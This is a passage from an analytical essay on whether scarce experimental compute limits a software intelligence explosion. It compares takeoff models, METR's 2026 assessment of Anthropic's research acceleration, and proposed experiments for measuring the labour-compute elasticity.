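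In Davidson and Houlden's model, the course of an explosion depends on three factors: the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research, and the distance to the physical limits of efficiency. The model could represent a shortage of experiments as a smaller initial speed-up or lower returns, but it has no σ that a reader could change to test this. Their 60% estimate is slightly higher than the 50% that Kokotajlo and Lifland reported from the unfinished work.

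The 60% estimate conflicts with a low elasticity between labour and experiments. By Davidson's measure, three years of AI progress means at least a thousandfold increase in effective training compute. If software efficiency now triples each year, gaining that much in one year requires progress about six times as fast, slightly more than the manufacturing elasticity allows with equal weights. Anyone who accepts both the estimate and the manufacturing elasticity must therefore believe that experiments will need less compute or become more informative, or that compute has a lower weight.

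### GATE

In GATE, investment in chips and research produces effective compute, which lets AI systems take over tasks. This automation raises economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI. The model calculates the investment path a planner would choose to maximize people's consumption over time. In early results, Epoch AI found that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the current level, though it was still checking how robust these results were.

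In GATE, a σ of 0.61 means that jobs AI can't yet do hold back the whole economy, not that AI researchers run short of experiments. GATE's overview divides effective compute only between training and running AI systems, and treats software research as something bought with money. That spending presumably pays for some experiments, but users can't hold compute for experiments fixed while labour grows. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* nevertheless groups GATE with Davidson's framework as a model in which experiment compute contributes to research.

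GATE also measures better algorithms on a single scale, which Epoch AI acknowledges misses improvements whose value depends on the amount of compute. If such improvements have been as important as Gundlach and colleagues believe, the model may overstate how much software would improve when compute stops growing. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with median settings, and that newer data on compute and algorithms move the forecast of Davidson's older framework from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

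### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures model treats experiments in more detail. It first uses a CES function to combine human and AI work on different coding tasks, with a default ρ of −2, or σ of one third, so a few tasks that AI can't do would limit coding output as a whole. It then allows for duplicated work and waiting, so quadrupling this labour only doubles its useful amount. A second CES function combines the result with experimental compute. As coding labour becomes abundant, compute increasingly limits the number of experiments, and further progress in coding matters less.

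In this model, the elasticity of one-third therefore limits only how far automating some coding tasks can make up for those not yet automated, and the limit disappears once AI systems can do them all. It is easy to mistake for the elasticity between labour and compute. If it were that elasticity, and the two had equal weights, unlimited labour could speed up research by only about 40%.

The model can still produce an explosion on fixed compute, because better research taste still helps after better coding no longer does. Suppose the number of experiments has reached its maximum and each 1% gain in software efficiency improves taste enough to make experiments t% more valuable. Progress then accelerates if r · t is greater than 1. If r is 1.5, t must exceed about 0.67. In their post, Kokotajlo and Lifland call an acceleration driven by taste alone a "taste-only singularity" and say that the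 fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve one.

So the elasticity between coding labour and compute doesn't determine this model's outcome by itself. A low value reduces what a million more coders could achieve, but the model places no similar limit on taste until AI systems approach the limits of intelligence. The evidence on taste is weak. Only some of the model's settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo calls this the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts its predictions about the speed of takeoff less than its predictions about when automated coders will arrive.

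With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%. One of his main reasons is that the model leaves out the possibility that a company with vast amounts of labour could move to kinds of research that need less compute. The other is the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which means that much of the increase doesn't concern software alone.

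### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. In Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as a range of tasks, some of which AI systems can do and others only people can.

Better software helps in two ways. It increases capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency, the amount of work they do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% and raises efficiency by η%. With λ for duplicated work and φ for the effect of past progress, an explosion requires both

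λ · η > 1 − φ (the efficiency condition)

λ · μ > (1 − σ) · (1 − φ) (the capability condition)

If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI systems become extremely productive at some tasks, but research is held back by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves fast enough, AI systems can do nearly everything, but the chips can't run enough of them to keep up with the growing difficulty of research. The elasticity σ appears only in the capability condition. A higher σ makes that condition easier to meet because abundant AI work then makes up for more of the missing human work.

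Dividing each left side by its right side gives two kinds of returns, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates them from growth rates in natural logarithms per year. Efficiency has grown at about 0.92 and the staff of leading laboratories at about 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 1.07.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. Half the weight goes to the highest, which measures how fast open models have come to need less compute to run at a fixed score on a science test. The lowest, from Gundlach and colleagues, counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. Using it alone would reduce the efficiency returns to about 0.1.

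Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to better software. The share of research that AI systems can do at a given horizon depends on how much of the work consists of tasks of each length. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI systems take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability returns are 3.45.

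Tadepalli fits that conversion to only 15 METR tasks, those that took people more than four hours. If he includes all tasks that took more than one hour, each doubling lets AI take over only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4.

To account for this uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower returns in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produces an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest do.

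### Why σ explains only 2% of the variation

Learning the true value of σ would remove 2% of the variance in whether Tadepalli's model produces an explosion. The table below shows why. The returns use his central values for the other inputs. The shares for σ = 0 and σ = 0.61 are rough calculations from his published ranges, and the last share is his own figure for how often the efficiency condition holds.

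| σ between research tasks | Capability returns | Share of draws with an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | About 35% |
| 0.61 | 3.45 | About 55% |
| 1 or more | No limit | 56% |

At the central values, the capability condition holds even if σ is 0, and σ has no effect on efficiency. σ can change the outcome only in draws where capability improves slowly. For example, if each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, the condition fails when σ is below about 0.47.

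The 2% figure also understates the importance of σ. Raising σ from 0 to 0.61 increases the share of explosions by about 20 percentage points. But even if σ were known exactly, the outcome would remain very uncertain because efficiency is also uncertain. Most of the values Tadepalli tests also give shares close to 50%.

None of this shows whether compute for experiments is a bottleneck. Tadepalli calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and says it "appears nowhere in the model". He keeps σ below 1 throughout, so the 2% can't show what happens when σ rises above 1 and the inputs change from complements to substitutes. In his model, a σ above 1 automatically satisfies the capability condition but leaves the efficiency condition unchanged, which is why the share stops at 56%. When the inputs are labour and experiments, whether σ is above 1 can determine the result by itself.

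Treating Tadepalli's research output as the cognitive labour L in the CES function, with research compute fixed, adds experiments to his model. If labour and experiments are substitutes, the share of draws that end in an explosion stays at 49%. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, both kinds of returns have to exceed 2 instead of 1, which happens in only about 4% of draws. If labour and experiments are complements, an explosion never happens. Compute bottlenecks could therefore eliminate almost all the explosions in his model, unless better software lets the laboratory run more useful experiments or learn more from each one.

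Tadepalli's model may also understate the chance of an explosion. It treats an AI system with better research taste than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks. Tadepalli says that fully automated research, which the argument about a million AI researchers assumes, would need a different model.

### When automation outruns the bottlenecks

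Davidson and colleagues are more optimistic about bottlenecks. In their model, discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI systems take over tasks fast enough.

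Tadepalli's ceiling helps explain why the speed of automation matters. Suppose σ is 0 and AI labour is unlimited. If people have to do 10% of the tasks forever, research can never go more than ten times as fast as it would with people alone. But if that share halves every year, the ceiling doubles every year. With σ at 0.61, the same halving raises the ceiling almost sixfold a year. A ceiling that rises this quickly need not stop growth from accelerating.

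This is a good answer to the objection that some research tasks will remain hard for AI, but it doesn't answer the objection about experiments. AI systems can write the code for an experiment, decide whether to run it and interpret the results, but the experiment still has to run on chips. Once AI systems have taken over every human task, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips is in the situation that worries the sceptics.

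The economic feedback loop can ease the compute bottleneck, because a growing economy can pay for more chips. The result is therefore relevant to real laboratories, which keep buying chips, but it is no longer about software alone. Six years is also long enough to build chip factories, whereas the sudden explosion that Forethought considers would take less than a year.

Faster automation could ease the shortage of experiments if AI systems learned by reasoning what researchers now learn by training models. This would lower compute's weight in the CES formula. At the manufacturing elasticity, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the ceiling on research effort from 5.7 to 32 times today's level, and lowering it to 0.1 would raise the ceiling to more than 300 times. Lifland also adjusts for research that needs less compute, but he does so by judgement, outside the model. Cunningham and colleagues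 measure feedback directly instead of choosing a σ, and they list research taste among the things they have yet to model.

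## What automated research shows so far, and how the elasticity could be measured

In 2026, leading laboratories began adding AI labour much faster than chips. This is a small version of the change that takeoff models are meant to predict, so it might show how well thinking can replace experiments. The clearest sign is OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from the GPT-5.6 launch post.

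The statement says how many times larger the share became, but not how large it was. Suppose, for illustration, that the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, and that OpenAI's research compute grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 1.8-fold in six months. Compute for coding agents would have grown about 180-fold, and compute for everything else 1.6-fold. OpenAI evidently thought the agents were more valuable than the experiments those chips could have run.

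If coding agents take a growing share of spending as they get cheaper, that would normally suggest that σ between AI labour and human labour is above 1, since the agents mostly write code that people used to write. It would be only weak evidence about whether AI and human labour together can replace experiments.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. From this figure, METR researcher Thomas Kwa concludes that, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output in every model he tried (Kwa 2026). He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

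Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double the other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that extra code can partly make up for other work or that much of the code is padding.

Some of the code may add little value even if it isn't padding. One reader of Kwa's note wrote that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before. In AI research, testing an idea also takes chips. Either way, coding and the other work are both cognitive labour, so the code figure helps show how much L has grown but doesn't show what happens when L outgrows compute.

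### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 comes closer to measuring research itself. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi, quotes the main findings at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

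The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic document gave 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. METR estimates that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but this estimate is very uncertain.

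The index could exaggerate the change. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. This counts somewhat against the view that a lack of experimental compute is already holding research back. However, METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it says it is not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic also keeps adding chips, so a shortage of experimental compute might appear only after it stopped.

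Calculating an elasticity from the speed-up also requires knowing how much cognitive labour has grown. The only public figure comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

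The next table shows by arithmetic what would follow if the poll were right. It assumes that labour is 12 times what it would have been without AI, that experimental compute has kept to its old trend, that the two have equal weights and that λ is 1. It also assumes, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do, that growing training compute accounts for half of normal progress.

| ρ | Research effort, relative to no AI | Overall pace of progress, relative to no AI |
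|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| −0.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The 95% interval for the index, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the results for every elasticity from the manufacturing estimate to Cobb–Douglas, and METR's looser range of 1.3 to 3 includes the whole table. The guess about labour productivity matters even more than ρ. If staff are six times as productive rather than 12, Cobb–Douglas gives a pace of 1.7, which is below what the manufacturing elasticity gives for 12.

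Better data exist at Anthropic, where METR saw figures for headcount, training compute in many areas and spending on AI agents over time. These are close to what Whitfill and Wu had to guess in their regression. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

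Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of Anthropic's own data, made weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. Investors might like to hear that research is accelerating, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

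### Is the feedback strong enough?

The feedback test that Cunningham and colleagues propose depends on how much research effort rises when models improve, so it doesn't require knowing how much labour has grown. They have values for the other two quantities in the test, r and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and use them to work out how much research effort would have to rise.

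They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, a 1% increase in training compute goes with about 0.065 more points on the index, and they assume that a 1% gain in efficiency does the same. They set r to 1, so the loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by more than 1%. One full point must therefore raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

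The recent record suggests less. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering, but by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

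The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and in the highest, by Ho, efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that value, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would be enough. The average over 16 points may also obscure a recent rise. If all the benefit had come from the last eight points, the recent gain per point would already be above 15%.

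Other corrections lower the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain works out to 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that people's productivity is not the same as research effort, because labour is only one input. With equal weights on labour and compute, a fourfold increase in labour doubles research effort under Cobb–Douglas and multiplies it by 1.8 at ρ = −0.4. The gain per point is then about 4% in both cases, so the elasticity hardly affects the comparison at this stage.

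The paper also estimates the missing number a second way, and the result is more pessimistic. If laboratories minimise costs, a 1% increase in effective AI labour raises research effort by 1% multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older estimates of how far extra inference can substitute for a better model imply that one point on the index is worth roughly 15–30% more AI labour. Even at 30%, reaching the 15% threshold would require half of all research spending to go on AI researchers, and at 15% no share would be high enough. But the 15–30% range comes from dividing one study's result by another's, although the two used different tasks and models, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as out of date. The share of spending is also unknown, though OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it is rising fast.

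The October polls suggest the opposite. If research effort at Anthropic had doubled along with self-reported productivity between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, the loop would pass the test unless the newer model was more than about 4.5 points better. But a Slack poll is weak evidence for that conclusion. In a note on their paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

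### Asking managers

This kind of calibration measures how strong the feedback is today, but learning how quickly extra labour loses its value requires varying labour and compute separately. The cheapest method Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

The three answers are the factors by which a manager expects progress to increase from doubling labour or compute alone (a and b) and from doubling both (c). Under Cobb–Douglas, a × b = c, regardless of compute's weight or how much work the researchers duplicate. If labour and compute are complements, a × b is less than c. For example, a manager who thinks that doubling both would double progress, but that doubling either alone would achieve nothing, would give answers where a × b is 1 and c is 2, which implies fixed proportions.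 The survey could therefore show whether managers believe in an extreme bottleneck.

It couldn't settle the actual dispute. With equal weights and λ = 1 again, doubling labour would raise research effort 1.41-fold if ρ is 0 and 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4. The product a × b would be 2 in the first case and 1.91 in the second. A manager who rounded 1.38 to 1.4 would erase more than half of the gap between 1.38 and 1.41, and nobody knows their own laboratory well enough to give a meaningful second decimal place.

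Similar surveys have also had discouraging results. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that a staff survey about the use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall risk. The problems included the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Managers could answer a question about a hundredfold increase in researchers less precisely and still be informative, since the two elasticities predict gains of 10-fold and 3.9-fold. But no manager has ever had a hundred times as many researchers, so they would be guessing at the effect in dispute.

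### How large a change an experiment needs

The same arithmetic applies to experiments. Suppose a company gives some teams extra labour, leaves their compute unchanged and compares them with ordinary teams. Research is unpredictable, so assume that teams with identical resources typically differ in their results by a factor of about 1.6. The last column shows how many teams each group needs for an 80% chance of distinguishing ρ = −0.4 from Cobb–Douglas at the 5% significance level.

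| Increase in labour | Research effort at ρ = 0 | At ρ = −0.2 | At ρ = −0.4 | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | About 6,800 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | About 60 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | About 5 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10.4 | 4.9 | About 2 |

No company has 6,800 research teams, but a very large one could conceivably have 60, and five is easy. Distinguishing Cobb–Douglas from ρ = −0.2, the lower end of Davidson's preferred range, takes about 230 teams in each group with a tenfold increase and 15 with a hundredfold one. The smallest numbers are optimistic, because the formula is most accurate for large samples. Even so, a useful experiment has to change the ratio of labour to compute by at least a factor of ten, and preferably by a hundred.

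A single large change isn't enough, however, because these figures take compute's weight as known. If labour and compute have equal weights and ρ is −0.4, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 3.9-fold. Cobb–Douglas with a weight of 0.7 on compute gives 4.0. The two can be told apart only at other sizes:

| Increase in labour | ρ = −0.4, equal weights | Cobb–Douglas, compute's weight 0.7 |
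|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 7.9 |

The experiment therefore needs either several sizes of change or groups in which compute changes too. With a group for each of the managers' three cases, the weights drop out again. Under Cobb–Douglas, a × b equals c. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, a × b is only 60% of c if every change is tenfold, and 15% if every change is a hundredfold.

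### Randomising compute and labour

Ho and Whitfill proposed roughly this kind of experiment in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A funder or company would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how the budget affects the improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomise the number of staff. They admit this is expensive, and in September 2026 they still listed it among the data they hoped for and cited no results from such a trial.

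Cutting a team's compute is cheaper than adding labour, and in a CES function it provides the same information. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so a team with a hundredth of its usual compute would have a hundredth of the research effort of the same team with its usual compute and a hundred times the labour. Compared with normal, the research effort of the team with less compute would fall to 10% under Cobb–Douglas and to 3.9% at ρ = −0.4. The company would lose some output from a handful of teams but free most of their chips for others.

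AI agents also make it possible to increase labour by amounts that economists could not test before, such as multiplying a firm's workforce by a hundred for a month. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using agents in the randomised trial as a cheaper replacement for people. A laboratory could give one project ten agents, another a hundred and another a thousand, each with the same budget for experiments.

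An experiment can measure the elasticity only if its agents are capable enough. If a thousand agents got stuck on the same problem because they lacked ability, the result would look like a compute bottleneck. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and it concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This seems to be changing. In tests that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. An experiment with today's agents might still understate what more capable ones could do with the same chips.

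Even in a randomised trial, participants can bias the result by choosing which work to submit. METR (2026), in an update on its trials of AI assistance for software developers, found that it was systematically missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so it considers its estimate of the benefit a probable lower bound. The main cause seems to have been the developers' growing expectations of AI, although METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Researchers in a trial of compute budgets would have a similar reason to hold back their most compute-intensive projects, in case they drew a small budget. Teams with little compute would then seem to manage better than they could, and the estimate of σ would be too high. Experimenters could prevent some of this by fixing the list of projects before they announce the budgets.

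Borrowed ideas would also bias the estimate of σ upward. A team with few chips can learn from the discoveries of a better-equipped team nearby, but a whole laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has no such team to learn from. A short trial could instead underestimate σ for a forecast that covers several years, because substitution usually gets easier with time.

### Do small tests predict large models?

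Ho and Whitfill's second proposed experiment would test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. The results would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, because research needs near-frontier experiments only if small runs are a poor guide to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments can't settle this, because the researchers knew in advance which design had won.

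A better test would have researchers or AI systems rank a few hundred proposed improvements using only small runs, then try a random selection of them at much larger scale. Suppose the top tenth of the ranking contains 80% of the changes that help at scale. A laboratory could then run large tests on only that tenth, and each test would be eight times as productive. If the top tenth contained only 10% of the helpful changes, the ranking would be no better than chance and the sceptics would be right about the bottleneck. Repeating the trial with each new generation of AI systems would show whether better judgement improves the ranking.

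Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate better training data from better algorithms, because existing studies compare published models in which both changed at once. They say a software explosion could be less likely if most software progress turns out to come from data. They also suggest checking, without an experiment, whether advances come mainly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work.

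A commenter on their article doubts that this programme would yield much that machine learning research doesn't already cover, and would rather study what prevents AI systems from doing research tasks, such as their need for large amounts of data. Studying those obstacles would help to predict when AI systems can do the research, but it wouldn't show what a million of them could achieve on the same chips.

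Ho and Whitfill expect experiments to narrow the disagreement but not end it. Checking whether an improvement works at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it, and they have commercial reasons to keep the details private. The ratio of a × b to c is easier to share than most of what Anthropic redacted, because it would show how far thinking can replace experiments without revealing which ideas had worked.
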